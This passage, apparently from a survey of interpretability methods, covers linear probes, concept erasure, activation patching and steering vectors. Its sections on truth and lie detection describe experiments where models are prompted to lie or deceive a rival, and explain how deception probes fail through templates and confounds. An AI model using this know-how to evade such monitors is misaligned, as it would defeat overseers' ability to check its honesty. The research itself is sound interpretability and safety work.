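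The most accurate probes for restaurant service all responded almost fully to edits of the service opinion, with shifts of .84 to 1.19. Their shifts for food ranged from −.10 to .89, so checking only their response to service would not have shown which probes also responded to food.

### A perfect feature does not protect the probe

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use a nuisance even when the concept's own features already classify every example correctly. The proof covers probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression, the most common way to fit a linear probe, approaches the same solution if it runs long enough on classes that a linear boundary can separate.

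Suppose the first coordinate of an activation carries the concept and the second carries a nuisance variable. The positive examples are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally also classifies them correctly, with a margin of 1.41, so training produces equal weights. The resulting probe would misclassify a new positive example at (1, −2), even though its first coordinate matches that of the training example at (1, 1).

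In this example, the nuisance feature matches the label only half the time, so it is uncorrelated with the concept overall. It still affects the probe because it matches the label for the examples nearest the boundary. Kumar and colleagues show that a match near the boundary is enough, so balancing the overall counts reduces the risk without removing it. Trying to erase the concept by removing the probe's direction from the activations also removes part of the nuisance feature.

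### Finding truth without labels

The best-known dispute about correlated concepts is over "truth directions". True statements also tend to be probable, widely believed and the kind of thing a helpful assistant would write, so a probe that separates true statements from false ones might be measuring any of these properties instead of truth.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without labelling any answers as true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

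1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations and subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No". This removes most of the difference between the two words.
3. Train a linear probe to give each text a probability p of being true, by minimising

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

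The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rules out the trivial solution of answering 0.5 every time. The method does not determine which of the two resulting groups contains the true statements, so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. The most interesting result came from one model, UnifiedQA, after Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. In this case the probe recovered correct answers that the model did not give. (The other models mostly ignored the misleading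 prefix.)

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula is not specific to truth. For any yes/no property h of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe could answer p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the formula are zero, their lowest possible value. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them.

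Their experiments show that training often does find them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and applied the method to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The probe's accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50 percent, and in many runs it identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy. When they instead inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the probes learned Alice's opinion. A plot of the activations still showed some separation by the review's sentiment, but it was less prominent. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against this method of finding truth, but they don't show that a truth direction doesn't exist.

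In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the method of Burns and colleagues and a non-linear classifier that Azaria and Mitchell had trained with labels. They report in a short version of the paper, *still no lie detector for llms*, that both failed to generalise in very basic ways on LLaMA 30B. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, for example, failed on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs.

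### Truth or probability?

Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets partly in response to these failures. A probe trained to detect truth might instead detect how probable a text is. In their statements about which country a city is in, truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text correlated at .85. In the negated versions the correlation was −.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". They also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some of the datasets where true statements were improbable, so probability alone cannot explain the success of the truth probes.

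The best evidence for a general truth direction in "The Geometry of Truth" is that probes transfer between unrelated topics. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the equivalent statements with "smaller". In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, these probes classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95 percent accuracy. It is hard to think of a superficial feature that true statements about numbers and Spanish vocabulary share.

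The interventions give less clear evidence. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations in the 13-billion-parameter model by the difference of means from statements about cities and their negations. This moved the model's judgement of false Spanish statements 85 percent of the way to its judgement of true ones, and 97 percent of the way in the other direction. But a shift computed the same way from the likely and unlikely text, which has nothing to do with truth, moved the judgements 70 and 54 percent of the way. Truth and probability had a correlation of .95 in the Spanish statements, so this test could hardly tell them apart. Repeating it on negated statements would be more informative. Marks and Tegmark also accept that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from being "commonly believed".

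Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give a plausible reason for a model to learn a truth direction in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. True statements may tend to appear together, in which case tracking truth helps to predict the text that follows. They trained a one-layer model on such data, and it first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly. They also found support for the pattern in pretrained language models.

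### Negation, rewording and harder statements

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above every true one.

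We would expect this from a probe that measures whether a city and a country belong together, a confound that Marks and Tegmark had suggested. Such a probe would label "Paris is not in France" true because the pair matches, and "Paris is not in Australia" false because the pair does not match. In the middle layers, the probes began to work on negated statements too. Accuracy on simple statements therefore does not reveal that a probe from layer 5 measures a different concept from one in a later layer.

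A probe's results also depend on the model's training. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes on two open models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus, before and after fine-tuning on example answers. In both base models, probes trained on simple statements scored false negated statements higher on average than true ones, by 1.28 standard deviations in OLMo and 1.43 in Apertus. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe scored the true ones higher, by 0.69 standard deviations in OLMo and 3.05 in Apertus.

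A probe that fails on altered text may have learned the wrong feature, or the model may no longer distinguish true from false in that text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the second possibility by training new probes on each altered version of their datasets. Negation did not lower the scores of a non-linear probe trained this way, which suggests that the earlier failures on negated statements came from the probes. Typos, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish reduced the scores. However, on simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own true-or-false answers deteriorated faster than the probes as the text became stranger. A truth probe should get worse when the model no longer distinguishes true from false, so the drop in probe scores is not evidence that the probes measured the wrong concept.

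Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes transferred well between some kinds of statements but not others. Probes trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of .96 on factual statements about cities at layer 25. But a probe trained on statements counting how many of two cities were in a country scored only .57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored .82, so the activations for those statements contained linearly readable information about truth that the two-city probe missed. The researchers note that the five-city statements were also longer by design, and they did not check whether the model could answer them correctly.

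*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) included statements that were neither true nor false, and two-way truth probes often confidently classified them as one or the other. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a game in which a model should answer an ally truthfully but, when instructed to deceive, answer a rival falsely. With an ally, the true answer is always the one the instructions call for, so a probe trained only on those examples can't distinguish truth from following instructions. On examples where the model lied to a rival, such probes followed the truth in the middle layers and reversed only in later ones. The paper recommends training on both kinds of example, because a score below chance during a lie doesn't by itself show that the model no longer represents the truth.

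These results are evidence for a direction that separates true from false statements across topics and, in the later layers of some models, across negation. They do not show that every probe with high accuracy on simple facts measures what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published linear probes for truth, lies or deception and finds that they differ most in their choice of training data. For instance, a probe trained on bare statements about cities and Spanish words can perform poorly in chat conversations.

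### A perfect score and a shared template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) shows how a perfect score can mislead. The experiment compared the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, when it answered honestly and when it lied, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A linear probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on both of the others. This looks like strong evidence for a general representation of lying, since the probe had not been trained on lies about those other subjects.

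However, every lie came from a prompt that invited the model to play "a fiction game", and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A program that searched the prompt for the word "fiction" would also score 1.000 on all three subjects. Nyoma warns in the paper that the probe may have learned the template. Changing the subject could not test for this, because the template stayed the same. The probe also scored at least .965 at every layer, which is consistent with it detecting a feature of the prompt's wording that is available throughout the network.

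Nyoma then tested a second kind of lie, in which the model had to bluff to win a game. To compare different models, this experiment replaced each activation with its similarities to 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained and tested on the fiction template transferred between model families with an average AUROC of .933. When the type of lie changed as well, the average was .821. When the type of lie changed within the same family, the AUROC was .873. The probes had therefore learned more than the template's exact wording, but some of their success depended on it.

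The remaining .821 could partly reflect confounds that the two formats share, such as an instruction to say something false or a longer prompt. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the lying ones, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at .87 to .90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from .96 to nearly 0. Nyoma leaves the Phi-3 result unresolved because the padding affects that model unusually strongly. A better comparison would keep the fiction game in both conditions and have the model's character tell the truth in one and lie in the other.

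### Controls for wording and templates

The easiest control is to train a classifier on the text alone, without the model. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) explains why this matters for probes meant to detect whether a model has seen a text during training. On several common benchmarks, such a classifier achieved a high AUROC because the seen and unseen texts came from different periods and differed in topic and style. One published probe scored .698 on a benchmark of this kind, but only .540 and .519 when both sets of texts came from the same dataset. The model had seen the texts in that dataset only once or twice, however, so the real signal may have been weak.

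If a text classifier does as well as the probe, the dataset provides no evidence that the probe measures the intended concept, though it still might. The comparison is fair only if both use the same split, so if the probe is trained on one template and tested on another, the text classifier should be too. A text classifier that only counts words may also miss clues such as word order, which would make it too easy for the probe to beat.

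Subtracting the text classifier's score from the probe's does not completely solve the problem, because the classifier's score is itself an estimate. In one of Braun's tests, accounting for the uncertainty in this correction raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, so the result was no longer significant.

Minimal pairs, which differ in only a word or two, remove many of the correlated clues a probe could use in place of the concept. For *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 200 pairs in which the context determines whether an action is moral, such as lying to parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. Both sentences in a pair must go into the training set or both into the test set, so that the probe isn't tested on a sentence almost identical to one it was trained on. Even with this precaution, a classifier based on word counts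 was right 63 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The pairs came in four types, according to whether the moral difference depended on the motive, the target, the consequence or the people's roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of their decisive words. Success on the new type is better evidence that the probe measures the concept than a high score on new pairs of a familiar type. A probe for truth or lying can be tested in the same way by holding out whole sentence templates and ways of prompting, as well as individual facts.

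Editing the text is the most direct way to test for a specific nuisance, but the edits need checking too. In Klein's study, two further language models checked a sample of the edits and flagged 12 to 22 percent of the accepted negation edits for breaking the text or changing a fact, the opinion or its strength. For example, replacing "one-of-a-kind" with "not ordinary" adds a negation but also weakens the praise. Klein recommends that anyone who says a direction measures a concept should name the plausible nuisances and report the results for each. Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient, because a probe may still respond to a nuisance that nobody named.

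## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can pass every check described so far, including tests for correlated features, and still read something the model never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on tasks designed to make a property useless.

In one experiment, networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They were trained only on the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. In one type of network, a probe still identified the tense correctly 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent when the network was trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would score 50 percent. Much of the information about tense came from word vectors trained beforehand,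 since the figures fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent when the networks started with random ones.

Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task to control everything the network saw. Each example was a pair of strings made of the letters "a" and "b", and the network had to say whether both strings began with the same letter. They also inserted the letter "c" somewhere after the first letter of some strings, following one of four rules. The network solved every version of the task perfectly. The researchers then probed it for whether a string contained a "c".

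| Where the researchers inserted "c" | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| In half of the strings, at random | 90.3% |
| In the first string of a pair, if it began with "a" | 93.6% |
| In any string that began with "a" | 91.1% |
| In both strings, if they began with the same letter | 100.0% |

In the first version, "c" was pure noise, yet the probe detected it nine times out of ten. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 50.2 percent. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information. The researchers also tried to remove information about the letter by training the network against a second classifier that detected "c". In the random version, a new probe still detected "c" at least 94.5 percent of the time.

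### Removing a concept from the activations

A more direct test is to remove the property and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Researchers call this concept erasure when they alter the activations so that a linear probe can no longer predict the property. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, and call its weights w.
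2. Remove the part of every activation h that lies along w, by replacing h with h − (w·h / w·w)w. The probe now gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations, and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common label.

"Null It Out" tested a method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the direction it uses. The test used GloVe word vectors with strong male or female associations. Before erasure, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0 percent, so much of the information remained in a form that a linear probe could not read.

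In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used the method to find out which properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Any change to the activations might do some damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's accuracy was 94 percent before any change, because the input included the word it had to predict.

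| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
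| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes for phrase boundaries did far better than the 59 percent they would get by always guessing the same answer, but erasing the boundary information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only 4. This is good evidence that the final prediction depends on something in the erased directions.

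The result for grammatical relations is the weakest evidence, although it shows the largest drop in accuracy. The test removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which left only 30. Accuracy fell by 87 points, but removing the same number of dimensions at random lowered it by 82. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, accuracy fell to 4.7 percent with both targeted and random removal.

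### Erasing with fewer side effects

The two-coordinate example from the first section shows why the iterative method removes so many directions. In that example, the average activation was (1, 0) with the concept and (0, 0) without it, the best probe had weights (1, −0.8), and formality entered the activations along (0.8, 1). Removing the probe's direction moves the average with the concept to about (0.39, 0.49) and leaves the other at (0, 0). The averages still differ, so a second probe can detect the concept, with an AUROC of about 0.63. Removing the second probe's direction too deletes everything left, including formality.

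Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because, for the usual training losses, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's average activation. If all the classes share one average, the probe can't do better than giving the same answer every time.

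Erasure therefore only has to make the averages equal, and the simplest way is to project out the difference between them. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one such projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and disturbed other relations between words less.

The LEACE method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated. Then it removes the directions that separate the class averages, and finally it undoes the rescaling. With two classes, this simplifies to

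h′ = h − [w·(h − m) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ,

where m is the overall average, Δμ is the difference of means and w contains the weights of the best linear probe. The method measures the concept with the probe but subtracts it along the difference of means. If both classes in the example are equally common, the first coordinate becomes 0.5 plus 0.8 times the second, and the second doesn't change. The concept is gone and formality is intact. Setting the first coordinate to a constant would also hide the concept, but the average squared change would be about twice as large (1.25 against 0.61).

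Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT with 18 tags. Twenty rounds of the iterative method removed 360 dimensions without fully hiding the tags, whereas LEACE removed 17. LEACE also changed the conclusion about where BERT uses the tags. The iterative method did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Much of the damage the iterative method did in the earlier layers therefore probably came from removing other information.

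Researchers erased information about parts of speech at every layer of several language models, fitting each layer's eraser after altering the layers before it. They then measured how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of text, where fewer is better. For the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, erasure raised this from 0.62 bits to 1.96, while erasing random directions left it at 0.62. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.16, which is worse than predicting words from their frequency alone (2.90). The damage therefore depends heavily on the erasure method as well as the concept.

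The random control is also fairly easy to pass. A few random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually contain little of the variation between activations, so removing them barely changes the activations. A stricter control would erase another property that has the same number of classes and whose removal changes the activations as much.

### What a drop shows, and what no drop shows

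If erasing a concept reduces performance more than a well-matched control does, later layers respond to something in the erased directions. That may not be the named concept, because removing a probe's direction can also remove part of a correlated feature, as Kumar and colleagues showed. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the true labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so erasing them must have removed other information too.

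If performance doesn't drop after a property is erased, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have used the property in an earlier layer and no longer need it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and erased phrase boundaries from different layers, the effects were largest in the middle layers, around 5 to 7. Later layers can also rebuild what a researcher erases. After they removed the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

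Erasure may be less complete than it appears. Suppose a linear score is always 0 for one class, while for the other it is −1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both classes average 0, but the second class scores lower three quarters of the time, so reversing the score gives an AUROC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that equal averages do not rule out a useful ranking. Erasing a concept across a whole dataset can also leave it readable within part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a probe might still detect gender among nurses after erasure has hidden it across all professions.

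### Two copies of the same information

Erasing information can also leave the output unchanged because the model has another copy of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X.

A probe on either unit reads X perfectly. If we remove either A or B by setting it to 0, the other still produces the right output. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Removing both makes the output 0 every time.

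The same ambiguity affects the search for a "circuit", the smallest part of a network that can produce the behaviour on its own. Unit A and unit B are each enough without the other, and preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle which one belongs in the circuit, because the two are interchangeable.

Forcing a unit to 1 gives more information than removing it. When X is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output to 1, so the output responds to each unit. Only an explanation that includes both units predicts these results. We know which interventions to try in this network, but in a language model the copies may be spread over several layers and may matter only for some inputs. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found a related problem, which they called the "hydra effect", when they removed a component of a language model and other components partly compensated for it.

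### Swapping values between runs

Activation patching replaces part of the activation from one run with the corresponding part from another. To patch along a single direction v of length 1, researchers run the model on two inputs, record the activations h and h_s, and continue the first run with

h′ = h + (v·h_s − v·h)v.

This gives h the second run's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. If v carries the concept and the model uses it, the output should change to match the second input's value of the concept. This is a more specific prediction than "performance will get worse", and the new value along v is one the model produces in ordinary use.

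Patching can still fail when the network holds a spare copy of the information. In the network with A and B, patching A alone should make the output match the second input. It does for three of the four combinations of inputs, but when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, B keeps the output at 1. Patching both units gives the expected output for all four combinations.

Researchers often don't know the direction v in advance. In distributed alignment search, they train the direction, or a subspace of several directions, so that patching it produces the outputs they expect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a direction found this way can control the output without being the one the model normally uses.

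The argument works even in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit carries x but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output if it were nonzero but is always 0.

If we patch the run on input 3 with the run on input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0), rescaled to length 1, the hidden units change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The patch appears to have found where the network stores x, even though the third unit, which determines the output in ordinary runs, still has its old value. The output changed because the patch used the difference between the inputs in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second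 unit, which is normally dormant. Patching either of these units alone would not have changed the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that, under this definition of an illusion, even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusory. The three-unit network can illustrate the objection. The direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of two perpendicular vectors:

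(0, 0, 1) = (⅓, −⅓, ⅔) + (−⅓, ⅓, ⅓)

Moving along the first vector never changes the output, since 2 × (−⅓) + ⅔ = 0. The second vector is dormant, because ordinary activations are multiples of (1, 0, 1) and have no component along it. The network's real pathway therefore also splits into a part that doesn't affect the output and a part that is dormant, so such a split can't by itself make an explanation wrong.

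Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides still disagree about what a successful patch shows. Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching altogether, but they think a successful patch shows only control over the output, and that further evidence is needed to show that the model uses the same direction when nobody intervenes. Wu and colleagues object to calling these results illusions. In the toy network, the case against (1, 1, 0) depends on treating the individual units as the real parts of the network, and in a language model it is often unclear what the real parts are.

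One practical response is to choose the direction without looking at the output, for example by taking a difference of means, and only then patch it. The direction can't then have been chosen for its effect on a dormant pathway, though patching it might still activate one by accident.

### Why the test has to assume linearity

Distributed alignment search usually looks for a rotation of the activations that gives each variable in a proposed algorithm its own coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task.

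The theorem requires a countable set of possible inputs and enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. Roughly, the match is possible because a complex enough map can identify each input from its activation. After any swap, the map can carry out the algorithm's computation and produce an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The network only has to preserve the input and respond to the activation it receives.

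Their experiments show that training can find such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the two names appear. With non-linear maps, patching gave the answer predicted by the algorithm every time in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

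Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this trivial success, but linearity then becomes an assumption of the test. If a linear map fails, the model may not use the variable, or may store it non-linearly. If a linear map succeeds, the result supports the algorithm and the linear encoding together. Researchers can't decide between linear and non-linear encodings by choosing the map that fits best, because a more flexible map will nearly always fit better.

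Sutter and colleagues found that the success of linear maps followed the model's progress during training more closely than the success of non-linear maps did. They admit that this makes the linear hypothesis more attractive, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes also gave the right answer more often than the model did, so they may have learned part of the task too.

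The paper's most useful check was to test the learned non-linear map on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, where it failed. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map trained on some examples will work on others. Testing a patch on new names and sentence templates, and repeating the search on a network with random weights, would therefore expose many of these empty matches.

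### How reliable the interventions are

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable Are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared several families of methods on two measures. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. They combined the two into a reliability score:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

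An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 would score 0.64 for reliability. For every method tested, improving one measure worsened the other. More reliable methods had larger effects on the model's behaviour, so a small effect may mean that the intervention was poor rather than that the model doesn't use the concept.

Non-linear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones. This is a problem given the result of Sutter and colleagues, because the methods that change a property most cleanly are also more flexible. However, Canby and colleagues measured completeness and selectivity with separately trained probes. A high score means that those probes detected the intended change, so its validity depends on whether they measure the right concepts.

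In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for what produces a probe's score. They approximated the feed-forward networks of the small model Gemma-2-2B with a sparse dictionary of features. For each prompt, they identified the features that contributed most to a probe's score and those that contributed most to the model's next token.

Removing the features that mattered only to a toxicity probe lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the next token changed it every time but left the probe's score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25 percent of cases.

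This separation is partly due to the design, which excludes features that matter to both groups. When Palit and colleagues removed those shared features, the toxicity score fell by 66 points and the next token changed in 38 percent of cases. The experiment also looked only one token ahead, but a model could recognise an insult and use that information several words later. Even so, most of a probe's score can come from features that have no effect on what the model writes next.

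### The board in Othello-GPT

The strongest evidence that a probe can read something the model uses comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so changing the colour of one disc can change which moves are legal.

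The researchers trained non-linear probes to read the contents of each square. To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe read a different colour on a chosen square, then let the model continue. Its predictions closely matched the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, so the model can't have been recalling games from its training data.

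Nanda and colleagues later moved the activations along the directions of their linear probes for "mine" and "yours" described in the first section. This changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the non-linear method had.

This evidence avoids several of the problems above. The researchers fitted the probes to the contents of the board, not to the moves they hoped to produce, so they did not search for directions that happened to control the output. Each intervention also implied a particular set of legal moves, which random damage to the activations would be very unlikely to produce.

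Later work questions how much of a "world model" this is. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 blog post, presents evidence that the model computes the board with many separate rules, each covering a few squares, rather than one general procedure. This evidence concerns how the model computes the board, and the model could still use the result.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on Othello and fine-tuned it to output the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the incorrect boards tended to allow the same next moves as the correct ones. The model may therefore rely mainly on the parts of the board that determine which moves are legal. The earlier interventions couldn't reveal this, because researchers judged them only by the legal moves the model predicted.

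## What steering with a vector shows and does not show

In the Othello experiments, researchers changed a model's moves by shifting its activations along a probe's directions. Steering applies the same idea to traits such as honesty or short-sightedness. For these traits, it is much harder to specify what the output should be than in Othello, which has a list of legal moves.

Contrastive Activation Addition is a popular way to build a steering vector. Joschka Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates it with a question about whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week:

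1. Write the question twice, ending one copy with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer.
2. Run the model on both copies and record the activation of the final letter at one layer. Braun used layer 13 of the 32 layers in Llama 2-7B-Chat.
3. Subtract the patient activation from the impatient one.
4. Repeat this for many questions, varying which letter stands for the impatient answer, and average the differences to get the vector s.
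5. When the model answers a new question, replace the activation h at that layer with h + λs, where λ is the strength. A negative λ should make the model more patient.

If the model then chooses the impatient answer more often, this is evidence that later layers respond to a shift of this size along s by making that answer more likely. It does not show that s is the model's representation of short-sightedness, because the shift might instead activate a correlated concept or favour a particular word in the output. Adding a vector can also push activations outside their usual range, which is less of a risk with patching.

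*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a vector that seemed to repair a model's reasoning but only changed its choice of label. A small Llama model had to say whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it, and it never reported a contradiction. With the vector added in a late layer, it identified all the contradictions it had missed. But on questions where the statement did follow, the same vector lowered accuracy from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, because the model now reported contradictions there too. Yuan and Vlachos had built the vector by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, and being right was almost perfectly confounded with giving a particular label. On three other reasoning tests, raising the label's score had the same effect as adding the vector.

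### Reliability from one example to the next

An average effect can hide many examples on which steering fails. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, made the first systematic study of individual examples, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and two chat models. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer that matched the behaviour, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the differences. A negative slope means the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. In several sets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, as we would expect from a vector with no consistent effect.

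Question format explained some of the variation. Although Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data, the vectors tended to work better when the matching answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". On some datasets, they also worked better for one of the letters "A" and "B" than for the other. In these cases, part of the measured effect depended on the answer's wording or position.

Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked when the prompts included added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, but the effects were weaker on average. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a drawback, because people often want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not already show.

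Braun looked for properties of the training activations that could predict these failures. Using 36 of the same datasets, Braun built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500. Steering shifted about a third of the test questions the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, which Braun measured by their average cosine with s.

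The lengths of the vectors show how much the differences disagreed. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, so their average, s, is shorter than they are. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as s, and in the least steerable ones more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset are equally long, a ratio of 2 implies an average cosine of 0.5 with s and about 0.25 with each other, so even the most steerable behaviours have offsets that agree only moderately. Fournier and colleagues found a slightly higher average, .295, for inflection in word2vec. A ratio of 4 implies an average cosine of only about 0.06 between differences.

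Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along s. Braun measured this with the discriminability index,

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

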